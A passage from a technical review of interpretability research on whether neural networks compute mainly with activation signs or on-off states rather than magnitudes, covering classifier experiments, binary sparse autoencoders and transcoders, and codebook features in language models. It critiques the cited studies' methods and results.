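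Göring and colleagues also checked whether neural collapse explains the result. Neural collapse is a late stage of training in which the activations for each class bunch tightly around their average. If this had happened, almost any summary of the activations would reveal the class. In plain SiLU networks on SVHN, assigning each image to the nearest class average gave at most about 70% accuracy, versus about 80% for the networks themselves, so the activations had not collapsed. They still did not report a comparison with an untrained network's signs.

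### Why magnitudes can average out in a wide layer

The explanation starts from the score for class $c$, where $d$ is the width of the last hidden layer:

$$f_c = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{cj} S_j M_j + b_c.$$

Let $\mu_j(S_j)$ be unit $j$'s average magnitude when it has the sign $S_j$. This is the best guess at $M_j$ from the sign alone, in the sense of having the smallest average squared error. Writing $M_j$ as this average plus a deviation gives

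$$f_c = \underbrace{\sum_j w_{cj} S_j\, \mu_j(S_j) + b_c}_{\text{sign-only score}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j w_{cj} S_j \left[M_j - \mu_j(S_j)\right]}_{\text{residual}}.$$

The split is exact. Subtracting the scores of two classes splits the lead of one over the other in the same way.

Suppose that each unit's sign adds $m$ to the correct class's lead on average. The sign-only lead is then $dm$. If the deviations in the residual are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of $s$, their variances sum to $ds^2$, so the residual is typically about $s\sqrt{d}$. With $m = 0.05$ and $s = 0.5$, a layer of 64 units has a sign-only lead of 3.2 and a typical residual of 4, so magnitudes often decide the class. With 4,096 units, the lead is 205 and the typical residual is 32, so they rarely do. This is the same averaging argument as for binarised AlexNet, with signs added.

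(The residual still grows with width in this example, which would matter in a regression network.)

In practice the advantage grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d}$. Göring and colleagues report that in six-layer SiLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, the typical ratio of sign-only lead to residual rose from about 4 to about 9 as width increased from 64 to 4,096 units. It would have grown eightfold if $m$ and $s$ had stayed fixed. At 12 layers, it rose from about 6 to about 10. One possible reason is that the deviations are sometimes correlated, so they don't cancel as well. In SVHN networks at least 512 units wide, the average correlation reached about 0.6 in some cases, because most units were always on or always off and few still varied.

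Depth matters too. The sign-only classifier agreed with the full network on fewer than 35% of SVHN images when the network had one hidden layer, whatever its width, but on more than 90% when it had six layers of at least 64 units. A network with one hidden layer therefore depends on its magnitudes.

### The bound on disagreement

Göring and colleagues turn the comparison of lead and residual into a theorem. For an image $x$, let $Z(x)$ be the size of the sign-only lead divided by the typical residual, taken for whichever rival class makes this ratio smallest. "Typical" here means the root mean square over inputs with the same sign code and the same predicted class. With $C$ classes,

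$$P(\text{full and sign-only classifiers disagree}) \;\le\; (C-1)\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{Z(x)^2}\right].$$

The classifiers can disagree only if, for some rival class, the residual is at least as large as the sign-only lead. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this for one rival is at most the mean squared residual divided by the squared lead, which is at most $1/Z^2$. Summing over the $C-1$ rivals gives the bound. The bound requires only finite mean squared residuals and no exact ties between classes. The claim that $Z$ grows as $\sqrt{d}$ also requires that the mean squared residual grows no faster than $d$ and that the average contribution per unit doesn't shrink.

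For ten classes, the bound on disagreement is 9% if the ratio $Z$ is 10 on every image, but 100% if it is 3. Because the bound averages $1/Z^2$, images with a tiny lead can push it above 9% even when the typical ratio is 10. When nearly every image has its own code, $Z$ can't be measured directly because there are no other images with the same code to average over. Göring and colleagues instead estimate it by treating the units' deviations as uncorrelated.

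For tanh networks the ratio is only about 0.5, so the theorem doesn't help. Göring and colleagues attribute this to tanh's symmetry. With asymmetric functions, the sign-only lead contains an extra constant that can enlarge it, and they suggest that this is why modern transformers favour such functions. But the constant is the same for every image, and whatever it adds to class $a$'s lead over class $c$, it subtracts from $c$'s lead over $a$. It acts like a bias, which a tanh network can also learn, so it can't explain why leads are larger for all classes. The measured leads do differ, with a median sign-only lead of 2.89 for SiLU and 0.95 for tanh in the widest and deepest networks on CIFAR-10.

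The theorem covers only the last hidden layer and takes that layer's signs as given. It doesn't address how the network produced them.

### Random magnitudes with clean signs

Göring and colleagues use two interventions, each of which alters every hidden layer of a trained network. The first replaces magnitudes with random numbers while forcing the signs to match those recorded on an undisturbed run. The second flips a random selection of signs.

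When every magnitude was randomised, ResNet-18 networks kept 93–95% accuracy with all four activation functions. The accuracy of plain tanh networks on SVHN fell only from 80% to 78%, but plain ReLU networks lost about 36 points. Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about chance, and flipping 10% was enough to do this in the ResNets and the plain tanh networks.

The plain networks rank in the opposite order to the one the theorem would suggest. Asymmetric functions have higher ratios, but tanh networks tolerated random magnitudes far better. This may be partly because tanh saturates at a magnitude of 1, so strongly driven units already have nearly the same magnitude.

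Göring and colleagues describe the interventions as isolating one channel at a time. Enforcing the clean signs does keep sign errors out of the magnitude test, but it also makes the two tests asymmetric, because sign flips have no matching protection against damage that spreads to later layers.

In a plain network with enforced signs and every magnitude random, each layer outputs its recorded signs multiplied by random numbers, regardless of what the previous layer computes. The final scores depend only on the last hidden layer's recorded signs, the random numbers and the output weights, so deleting all the earlier layers wouldn't change them. Replacing every magnitude is therefore a noisy way of binarising the last hidden layer, and it can't show whether the network needs magnitudes in earlier layers. The same is true of a ResNet if the replacement includes the outputs of its blocks.

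Studying an earlier layer requires altering it and running the later layers on the result. Jung and colleagues did this by binarising one layer at a time in frozen networks, and accuracy fell most when they binarised the middle layers. They also replaced each activation with the number of active paths leading to it from the input. This count can take many values but depends only on on-off states. On handwritten digits it preserved more accuracy than the plain on-off pattern, so some of what a magnitude adds there can be recovered from the patterns of earlier layers. It gave no advantage on CIFAR-10, where path counts were almost uncorrelated with the size of the pre-activations.

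### Inactive ReLU units and pooling

ReLU units never output negative numbers, but the sign code gives inactive units a sign of −1. If the experiment also gives them random magnitudes, their outputs become negative, and the next layer has never received negative inputs. Göring and colleagues don't specify whether inactive units get a random magnitude or stay at zero.

The difference could be large. Suppose that all magnitudes are replaced with the same number $m$, and write the sign as $2g_j - 1$, where $g_j$ is the gate. The score for class $c$ becomes

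$$\sum_j w_{cj}(2g_j - 1)\,m + b_c \;=\; 2m\sum_j w_{cj}\,g_j \;-\; m\sum_j w_{cj} + b_c.$$

The middle term is the same for every image but differs between classes, so it acts as an untrained change in each class's bias. This could explain some of the 36 points that plain ReLU networks lost. It probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because ReLU ResNets would have the same shift, but they lost little.

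Flipping the signs of ReLU activations tests how a network responds to impossible values rather than to a different on-off pattern. An inactive unit outputs zero, which stays zero when multiplied by −1, so flipping never switches a unit on. Flipping an active unit's sign makes its output negative, which a ReLU cannot produce.

ResNets have an advantage over plain networks because they average each channel over all positions in the image before the final classifier. With the 32-by-32-pixel images used here, the last block has a 4-by-4 grid of positions per channel. If a filter is on at four of the 16 positions in one image and at 12 in another, its average is three times as large in the second, even when every active position has the same magnitude. The classifier therefore still receives a graded number that reflects how much of the image the filter responds to.

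Pooling also reduces noise. If the random magnitudes follow a half-normal distribution (the absolute values of draws from a bell curve centred on zero), their standard deviation is 76% of their mean. Averaging over 16 active positions reduces that to 19%. The ResNet results are good evidence that a classifier doesn't need the strength of each response at each position, but they don't show that it can work without graded quantities.

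The decoding test on ResNets uses a coarser summary. It divides each channel's grid into four patches and records whether more than half of the positions in each patch are positive, so it finds neighbours using less information than the network's own classifier has.

### The size of the two disturbances

Replacing every magnitude and flipping a fifth of the signs change a layer's output by similar amounts. A natural measure of the change is the cosine of the angle between the original and altered output vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

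Flipping each sign with probability $p$ leaves the length of the list unchanged. Each unit contributes $h_j^2$ to the inner product if its sign survives and $-h_j^2$ if it doesn't, so the expected cosine is

$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p,$$

or 0.6 for 20% of signs. For random magnitudes, suppose that the old and new values are independent draws from the same half-normal distribution. The signs agree everywhere, so in a wide layer the cosine is close to

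$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[M]^2}{\mathbb{E}[M^2]} = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64.$$

By this measure, randomising every magnitude is equivalent to flipping about 18% of the signs. Giving all units the same magnitude has a smaller effect, with a cosine of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, the same as flipping 10% of signs. Anderson and Berg (2017), in *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*, derive that figure as an angle of about 37 degrees. They point out that this angle is small for high-dimensional vectors, because two unrelated vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular.

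Magnitudes are all positive and share an average, so random magnitudes still resemble the originals, whereas random signs average to zero and preserve nothing. Much of the advantage of signs therefore comes from geometry, and would appear in any computation that depends mainly on the direction of a layer's output.

The size of the change to a layer's output doesn't alone explain these results. Flipping 10% of signs changes the output less than randomising all the magnitudes does (similarity to the original output is 0.8 against 0.64), but it reduced the accuracy of ResNets and tanh networks to chance.

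Errors accumulating across layers probably explain much of this. In a wide network with random weights, no biases and units that output −1 or 1, wrong signs in one layer cause wrong signs in the next, where the experimenter then flips another 10%. By the angle formula for random layers, the share of wrong signs is 10% in the first layer, 26% in the second, 37% in the third and 44% in the fourth. By the eighth it exceeds 49%, close to the 50% expected from random signs. Trained weights may correct some of these errors, but the sign-flip test does not restore the signs between layers. The magnitude test enforces the signs, which stops errors from building up.

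Averaging also protects a single wide layer against random sign flips, as it does against random magnitudes. Suppose that 1,024 units each contribute 0.2 on average to the correct class's lead, with a root mean square of 1. The lead is then about 205. Flipping 20% of the signs at random reduces it to about 123 on average, with a standard deviation of about 26, so the correct class would almost always keep its lead. If the accuracy of a network like this falls to chance, most of the damage must have come from earlier layers.

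A fairer comparison with random magnitudes would flip signs only in the last hidden layer, because in a plain network the random-magnitude result also depends only on that layer. Another option is to disturb either the signs or the magnitudes in one earlier layer at a time and let the rest of the network run without intervention.

### Activations the network never produces

Both interventions create combinations of activations that don't occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this matters. One harmless case involves "behaviorally binary" directions, where later computation depends only on the signs along those directions. Any magnitude with the same sign then gives the same output, however unnatural it is. This is a strict version of the hypothesis that magnitudes don't matter,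 and randomising magnitudes tests it directly.

Their harmful cases involve hidden pathways, parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active under an intervention. In one example, three ReLU units feed a score that is positive for class A and zero for class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B input makes its score positive, so the intervention appears to work. But for one of the two class-B inputs, the whole score comes from a unit that no natural input turns on, so the result is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

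Sign flips are vulnerable to this problem because they can activate later units in combinations the network never learned to handle. If accuracy falls to chance, that may show only that the network is fragile under unnatural input. The finding that accuracy survives random magnitudes is more robust. When every magnitude in a plain network is replaced, only the linear output layer comes after the last enforced signs, so no later units can form a hidden pathway.

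Interventions in the middle of a network don't have that protection. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models. They found that an intervention could produce the expected answer through these pathways, and that its distance from natural activations did not reliably indicate when this happened.

### Training same-class images to have different codes

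In the training test, Göring and colleagues examined whether a network can generalise if images of the same class don't share a sign code. They added a penalty to the training of plain networks on SVHN. To compute it, they replaced each unit's gate with a steep but smooth function of its pre-activation, scaled each image's list of gate values to length one, and penalised the squared inner product between the lists for images of the same class. The penalty is smallest when such images activate entirely different units.

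A SiLU network with eight layers of 1,024 units still reached 97% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was only about 40%, compared with about 83% for a normally trained network. On average, only 34% of a training image's five nearest neighbours by sign code shared its class. ReLU and GELU networks behaved similarly, while tanh networks were less affected. Across normally trained SiLU networks of many sizes, the share of same-class neighbours had a rank correlation of 0.83 with test accuracy, and the penalised networks followed the same trend.

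Göring and colleagues infer that generalisation requires same-class images to have similar sign codes. Their experiment shows that a network can memorise its training data without this similarity and then do badly on new images, but the penalty doesn't separate the effect of signs from that of magnitudes. If two images activate no units in common, their full ReLU activations are also at right angles, so training a classifier on one teaches it nothing about the other. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may affect correlated properties. A useful control would let same-class images share their active units and push apart only the magnitudes.

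A variant of the penalty that pushed apart the full sign codes, treating positive and negative signs alike, either made training unstable or left some ability to generalise. When half of the units are active, two images with unrelated sign codes can still have a quarter of all units active in common. This hints that, for ReLU-like functions, shared active units matter much more than shared inactive ones.

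### Signs in language models

All of these experiments use small images, but *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence on language models. It studies the residual stream, where each sign is that of a running total rather than an on-off gate.

Setting every magnitude in the final hidden state to 1, which leaves only the signs, preserved between 56% and 94% of top-5 accuracy in four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right next token (a word or part of a word) is among the five most likely. Shuffling the signs among dimensions reduced accuracy to zero. So the signs at this point hold much of what the model needs, but the worst-affected model lost 44% of its accuracy, far more than wide image classifiers lose. Keeping only the signs of the 800 dimensions with the largest magnitudes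 worked at least as well as keeping all the signs. The magnitudes therefore helped to identify which signs to trust, and selecting dimensions this way reintroduces some magnitude information.

In a second experiment, Nalagatla and colleagues let the rest of the model respond to the changed activations. They corrupted the subject of a prompt, which sharply lowered the probability of the right answer, and then restored the clean signs at one early layer while keeping the corrupted magnitudes. Across eight models, this recovered a median of 94–100% of the lost probability. Random signs made the right answer even less likely than the corruption had.

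This intervention lets all the later layers compute their own activations, unlike complete replacement in a plain network, so it is better evidence that they can work from clean signs. But the geometry favours signs here too. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, clean signs with unrelated magnitudes already point the residual stream within about 50 degrees of its original direction. The corrupted magnitudes may also resemble the clean ones, which would bring it closer. The experiment does not include the reverse comparison, restoring the clean magnitudes and leaving the signs corrupted.

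## Sparse autoencoders restricted to on and off

Researchers choose how a sparse autoencoder is built, so they can restrict its latents to on or off, then measure how much the explanations improve and how much the reconstruction worsens.

### Weak activations and exact strengths

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent trained on the small language model SmolLM2-135M. In the top 70% of its activations, the latent fires inside documentation strings in Python code. In the bottom 30%, it fires on a wide range of text that isn't code. "Python documentation" therefore describes the latent well only when it is strongly active. A latent that responds to unrelated things like this is usually called polysemantic.

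An evaluation can easily miss this. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate how well a latent's description fits the text that activates it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The Python latent would score high on its strongest activations and low on its weakest, so its overall score would depend on which activations the researcher sampled.

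Exact strengths can hide information too. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) gives an example in which later computation compares $x$, $2x-1$ and $5x-7$, where $x$ is the strength along one direction. The largest of the three is $x$ when $x$ is below 1, $2x-1$ when $x$ is between 1 and 2, and $5x-7$ when $x$ is above 2. One direction can therefore hold three unrelated properties, and a description of when it is active would not distinguish them. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) says activation strength is not well understood, and its default method discards it.

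### Separating detection from strength

Ordinary SAE training distorts the strengths. It penalises their sum in order to turn most latents off, but the penalty also weakens the latents that stay on. Suppose that one latent should have strength $a$ and the SAE gives it strength $f$. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, training minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, strengths of 1 and 3 come out as 0.8 and 2.8.

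Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, fix this by computing the two things separately. For an activation vector $x$, their Gated SAE outputs

$$\mathbb{1}\left[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\right] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\right),$$

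where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The left factor determines which latents are on and the right factor estimates how strong they are. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gating side, so it no longer shrinks the strengths. At many points in the models they tested, a Gated SAE needed half as many active latents as an ordinary one for a similar reconstruction. When they corrected only the strengths of an ordinary SAE and kept its directions, they got a small part of this improvement. Most of it came from learning better directions.

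The two sides share their weights up to a scaling factor for each latent, which makes the Gated SAE equivalent to one with a single encoder and the activation function

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \text{ if } z > \theta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With a threshold $\theta$ of 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.4 becomes 0 and one of 0.6 stays at 0.6. Lowering the bias of an ordinary ReLU by 0.5 would also turn the 0.4 into 0, but it would reduce the 0.6 to 0.1. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train the thresholds directly in *Jumping Ahead*, using a straight-through estimator and a penalty on the number of active latents.

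Human raters found the latents of Gated, JumpReLU and ordinary SAEs about equally interpretable. A threshold removes the weakest activations, but every latent above it still has a continuous strength that could carry hidden information. In the JumpReLU SAEs, fewer than 80 of 131,000 latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret.

### Setting every strength to one

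Quirke and colleagues remove the strengths altogether. They work mainly with transcoders, which have the same structure as SAEs but predict a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding a set of activations. Here the component is the MLP, the part of each transformer block that contains a hidden layer of units. Their binary skip-transcoder computes

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{Binarise}\left[\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\right] + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

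TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Binarise then replaces every positive number with 1. If $k = 2$ and the pre-activations are 5.0, 1.2 and 0.9, the result is (1, 1, 0), and the difference between 5.0 and 1.2 is lost. If the last pre-activation rises to 1.3, the result is (1, 0, 1). Magnitudes therefore still determine which latents are on, but later steps receive only the 1s and 0s.

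To train through the jump between off and on, Quirke and colleagues use the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, with a temperature of 2. In the usual form, this slope is $\frac{1}{2}\sigma(z/2)\,(1 - \sigma(z/2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. It equals 0.125 at $z = 0$ and about 0.05 at $z = 4$, so strongly active latents still get a training signal, whereas the estimator in most binary image classifiers gives them none.

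The term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ carries graded values around the latents, much like the shortcuts in Bi-Real Net. The continuous transcoders in the comparison also have this term, so the comparison is fair. But even if a binary skip-transcoder does well, on-off latents may not be able to reproduce the MLP without the skip term.

Quirke and colleagues mainly measured performance by cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the language model gives to the correct next token. They replaced the original component with the transcoder's prediction and recorded how much the cross-entropy rose. It rose more with binary transcoders than with continuous ones, though they plot the difference without giving figures. Binary transcoders also explained less of the variance.

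### Interpretability before and after weighting

To score a latent, Quirke and colleagues gave a language model 40 passages that activate it, sampled from its whole range of strengths, and asked for a description. The language model then had to use the description to sort 50 activating passages from 50 random ones. In a variant called fuzzing, it judged whether a highlighted token activates the latent. The score is

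$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true positives}}{2 \times \text{true positives} + \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}}.$$

If the judge finds 45 of the 50 activating passages and wrongly accepts 10 of the others, the score is $90/105 \approx 0.86$. A judge that accepted every passage would score $100/150 \approx 0.67$, so that is the baseline for a useful score.

On SmolLM2-135M, binary transcoders matched or beat continuous ones in fuzzing at every layer and every value of $k$. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent's score by how often it fires, the binary ones often did worse. Their abstract puts continuous coders slightly ahead overall on the weighted scores. The larger SmolLM2-1.7B gave a different result, with $k = 32$ and scores averaged over four layers:

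| Score on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

The binary transcoder does better on all four, though this was a single training run and the two identical scores of 0.670 could be a copying error. Still, the paper's negative conclusion is based on the smaller model.

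Weighting latents by how often they fire is reasonable, because the latents active on a typical token are mostly ones that fire often. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues for weighting by each latent's share of the total activation. Across hundreds of SAEs, it found that the latents with the largest shares were harder to interpret and more redundant. In a binary coder, all active latents have the same activation, so this weighting would be the same as weighting by frequency.

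However, scores weighted by how often each latent fires are hard to estimate from the 100 latents per layer that Quirke and colleagues sampled. Suppose that a transcoder has 32,768 latents and $k = 32$, so that an average latent fires on about 0.1% of tokens. Suppose also that a sample contains 99 such latents that score 0.9 and one that fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The unweighted average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57 because the frequent latent accounts for more than 80% of the firings in the sample, compared with less than 2% in the whole transcoder. Unless the sampling favours frequent latents, most samples will miss them, and they will dominate the weighted average in the few samples that include them.

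In layer 9 of SmolLM2-135M, the binary transcoder's most frequent latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no latent in the continuous transcoder fired on more than 10%. The activations that Quirke and colleagues show for one such high-frequency latent have no apparent theme.

The scores may also be too high for both kinds of transcoder. One binary latent with perfect scores was described as "the verb 'search' or its variants", yet it stayed off for several uses of "search" in the same passages. The random non-activating passages rarely contained the word, so the test didn't detect this.

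### Sparse probing

Quirke and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect concepts from a small number of latents, both before and after fine-tuning the transcoders to preserve the language model's predictions. The table gives scores and standard errors over three training runs on SmolLM2-135M.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, Gumbel | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
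| 0 | 69.4 ± 1.7 | 64.5 ± 1.7 | 69.5 ± 1.0 | 69.1 ± 2.1 | 64.0 ± 0.5 |
| 9 | 60.3 ± 0.4 | 66.9 ± 3.5 | 67.6 ± 0.2 | 60.4 ± 0.7 | 67.8 ± 1.5 |
| 18 | 64.7 ± 2.1 | 68.2 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 0.5 | 68.9 ± 0.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 0.8 | 76.8 ± 0.2 | 74.5 ± 0.5 | 77.3 ± 0.4 |

The Gumbel version divides the latents into $k$ groups, turns on the largest in each group, and adds random noise during training.

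In Quirke and colleagues' table, binary transcoders scored higher than continuous ones before fine-tuning in every layer tested except layer 0, with an average of 69.0 against 67.3. Fine-tuning left the order unchanged in all four layers, but made the binary lead in layers 9 and 27 clearer, from about two standard errors to more than four. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's statement that binary transcoders did worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards.

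This decoding test shows that concepts are easy to read from binary latents, but it doesn't show that the language model uses the concepts in binary form. These transcoders learned their latents under the on-off restriction, whereas binarizing an ordinary SAE discards its activation strengths after training.

### Why equal k is not an equal budget

Quirke and colleagues compare binary and continuous coders with the same number of active latents. That number doesn't fix how much information the latents can carry. If exactly $k$ of $n$ latents are on, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible sets, so the choice of set carries at most

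$$\log_2 \binom{n}{k} \text{ bits.}$$

Storing the strength of each active latent at $b$ bits adds at most $kb$ bits of information. For $k = 32$ and $n = 32{,}768$, the choice of which latents are active carries at most 362 bits. Storing strengths at 8 bits adds up to $32 \times 8 = 256$ bits, for a maximum of 618. At the same $k$, the binary coder therefore has under 60% of the continuous coder's capacity.

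An on-off autoencoder could make up for the lost strength information by turning on 59 of its 32,768 latents instead of 32. It could also keep $k$ at 32 and choose from more latents. Each doubling of the number of latents, $n$, adds about one bit per active latent, so replacing an 8-bit strength takes eight doublings, to 8.4 million latents. This amounts to having 256 copies of each latent, one for each level of strength.

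*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) does a similar calculation for an SAE trained on GPT-2, with an average of 65 active latents out of 25,000. It allows 7 bits for each strength and $\log_2 25{,}000 \approx 14.6$ bits to name each active latent, which gives 1,405 bits per token. That is an upper bound, because naming the latents one at a time also records their order, which doesn't matter. Without the order, identifying the active latents takes about 648 bits and the strengths take 455, about 41% of the new total.

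All of these figures are upper bounds, because some sets of latents are much more common than others and a coder may not need 8 bits of precision. Capacity also isn't the only thing that matters. The Gumbel version chooses one latent from each of 32 groups of 1,024, which allows only 320 bits, yet Quirke and colleagues report that this training method improves reconstruction. Still, we would expect a smaller bit budget to cause some of the rise in cross-entropy at equal $k$, whatever the strengths represent. A fairer comparison would match the coders on cross-entropy, letting the binary one use a larger $k$, and then compare interpretability. Explanations would then use perhaps 59 latents without strengths instead of 32 with them, and it isn't obvious which are easier to understand.

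### Did the polysemanticity move?

Quirke and colleagues suggest that binarisation pushes information from weak activations into latents that fire very often, moving polysemanticity to those latents rather than removing it. They suspect, but say they can't prove, that polysemanticity is impossible to eliminate. If so, they argue, trying to decompose activations fully into interpretable features is misguided.

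One of their experiments shows that the uninterpretable latents carry information that the language model uses. They sorted the latents of a binary transcoder by interpretability score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of firings, and switched off one group at a time. The groups had similar effects on the loss, except for two of the most interpretable, which had larger effects.

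They didn't test whether this is the same information that a continuous coder keeps in its weak activations. One could check whether the frequent binary latents predict those weak activations better than rare latents do. JumpReLU SAEs, which keep activation magnitudes, also have frequent latents that are hard to interpret, so binarisation can't be the only cause.

A latent that fires on half of all tokens may not be polysemantic, either. Suppose that the MLP's output contains a common component whose size varies from token to token. A continuous coder can track it by adjusting the strengths of whichever latents are active. A binary coder might use two latents that add $\frac{1}{2}$ and $\frac{1}{4}$ of the component, which gives four levels between 0 and $\frac{3}{4}$. If the levels are equally common, each latent is on for half of all tokens, with no theme that a reader could find in the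 text. Each would be one binary digit of a single quantity. (The skip path can handle any such quantity that is linear in the MLP's input, so this would apply only to the others.)

The results therefore show that removing activation strengths has a drawback in this design, and that average interpretability can rise while frequently active latents become less interpretable. They are too narrow to support a general claim about neural activations, especially since the weighted result didn't replicate in the larger model.

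### Penalising entropy instead of fixing k

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly targets latents that are often on. Its latents are also 0 or 1, but without a fixed $k$. For each latent, training measures the share $p$ of a batch of inputs on which it is on and adds a penalty proportional to $-p\log_2 p$. This expression equals 0.5 for a latent that is on for half of the batch and about 0.07 for one that is on for 1%. Another penalty applies when latents switch on and off together.

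They compared the on-off autoencoder with several graded autoencoders on Llama 3.2 models. The table shows the strongest general alternative, a top-$k$ SAE. A latent counts as interpretable if its score is above zero.

| Model and layer | Error (× 10⁻³), top-k / binary | Interpretable latents, top-k / binary | Average score, top-k / binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 2 / 4 | 2,614 / 2,249 | 0.439 / 0.422 |
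| 1B, layer 9 | 4 / 6 | 2,389 / 3,370 | 0.450 / 0.370 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 8 / 10 | 2,540 / 3,882 | 0.440 / 0.360 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 30 / 40 | 1,900 / 3,963 | 0.389 / 0.324 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 50 / 70 | 2,286 / 5,956 | 0.402 / 0.308 |

The binary autoencoder yields a larger number of interpretable latents in all layers except one, but in every layer it has a lower average score and a larger error. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard to put into words. They report that the binary autoencoder has the best average once some low-scoring latents are removed, though removing low scores raises any average.

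The scores aren't comparable with those of Quirke and colleagues. Here a language model checks each description only against tokens that activate the latent, so a description as vague as "common words" could score well.

Cho and colleagues also report that their autoencoder has no latents that fire on a large share of inputs, but their way of ranking activations makes such latents harder to see. Binary latents have no strengths, so the researchers rank them by how far each one departs from its average state, using $\log_2|h - p|$, where $h$ is the latent's current state (0 or 1) and $p$ is its average. A latent that is normally off scores near 0 when it turns on, while one that is on half the time always scores −1. Rare latents therefore rank first, and if the frequency counts use this ranking, frequent latents would mostly drop out of the counts.

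Cho and colleagues tested the role of strengths most directly by putting them back. They grouped the bits so that each latent had 2, 3 or 4 of them, which allows 4, 8 or 16 levels of strength, and kept the number of latents fixed. In layer 11 of the 1B model, the error fell by 30% with two bits per latent and by 40% with four. The average score was 0.360 with one bit and 0.371, 0.391 and 0.376 with two, three and four. It should have fallen if strengths mainly hid uninterpretable information. The number of interpretable latents dropped from 3,882 to 2,029, which they attribute to one graded latent replacing several binary ones.

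### Discrete codes inside the model

An autoencoder runs alongside a finished language model, which still computes with graded values. Tamkin and colleagues instead put the on-off restriction inside the model and fine-tuned the model to work under it. At chosen points, the model compares its activation vector with a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes. It replaces the activation with the sum of the $k$ codes closest in angle. Each code has a fixed length, so it is either present or absent, and the length of the original vector has no effect.

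They tested this on a model with 410 million parameters, predicting tokens in Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5 |
| 410M, attention heads, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7 |
| 410M, attention heads, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4 |
| 410M, MLPs, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5 |
| 410M, MLPs in 16 parts, k = 64 each | 2.57 | 48.5 |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8 |

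With eight codes per attention head, the model performs about as well as a model less than half its size. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, MLP codebooks with $k = 100$ do not reduce performance.

Tamkin and colleagues calculate that choosing 8 codes from 10,000 carries 91 bits, compared with 4,096 for a vector of 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each. But the larger model has 16 attention heads per layer, each with its own codebook, so a layer's attention can transmit up to 1,456 bits. The residual stream also stays continuous, so graded values can bypass the codebooks.

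Tamkin and colleagues got much lower accuracy when they froze the original model and trained only the codebooks on its attention heads. The 410M model reached 31.2% this way, compared with 46.2% when they fine-tuned the whole model, and the story model reached 47.1%, compared with 57.9%. They didn't tune these runs thoroughly, but the gap resembles the one in binarised image classifiers, which lost much less accuracy when they were retrained. The codes show how a language model can compute with on-off parts, but the original model probably computed differently.

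Interventions on a small model trained on sequences from a machine with 100 states confirmed that the codes have the effects their descriptions imply. Replacing the active codes in the MLPs with those of another state changed the model's predictions almost entirely to the ones for that state. Because codes have no strengths, the intervention didn't require choosing one.

In a test of steering the Wikipedia model towards a topic, activating one football code in each relevant codebook raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 47.5%. Replacing all eight active codes with copies of the football code raised it to 95%. Eight copies of a code add up to a vector in the same direction but eight times as long, so the stronger intervention used a magnitude that the codebook was meant to rule out. It also removed the seven other codes, which may account for part of the difference.

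## Discarding the strengths of existing latents

Autoencoders trained to be binary learn latents that suit the restriction, so they can't show how much the strengths matter in an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers can test that by removing or coarsening the strengths in a trained SAE without changing its latents. They often use a threshold, which removes weak activations and also erases the differences between strong ones. For example, a threshold of 1 turns strengths of 0.4, 3 and 20 into 0, 1 and 1. Removing the weak activations might help a classifier even if erasing the differences between strong ones hurts it.

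### Two studies of text classification

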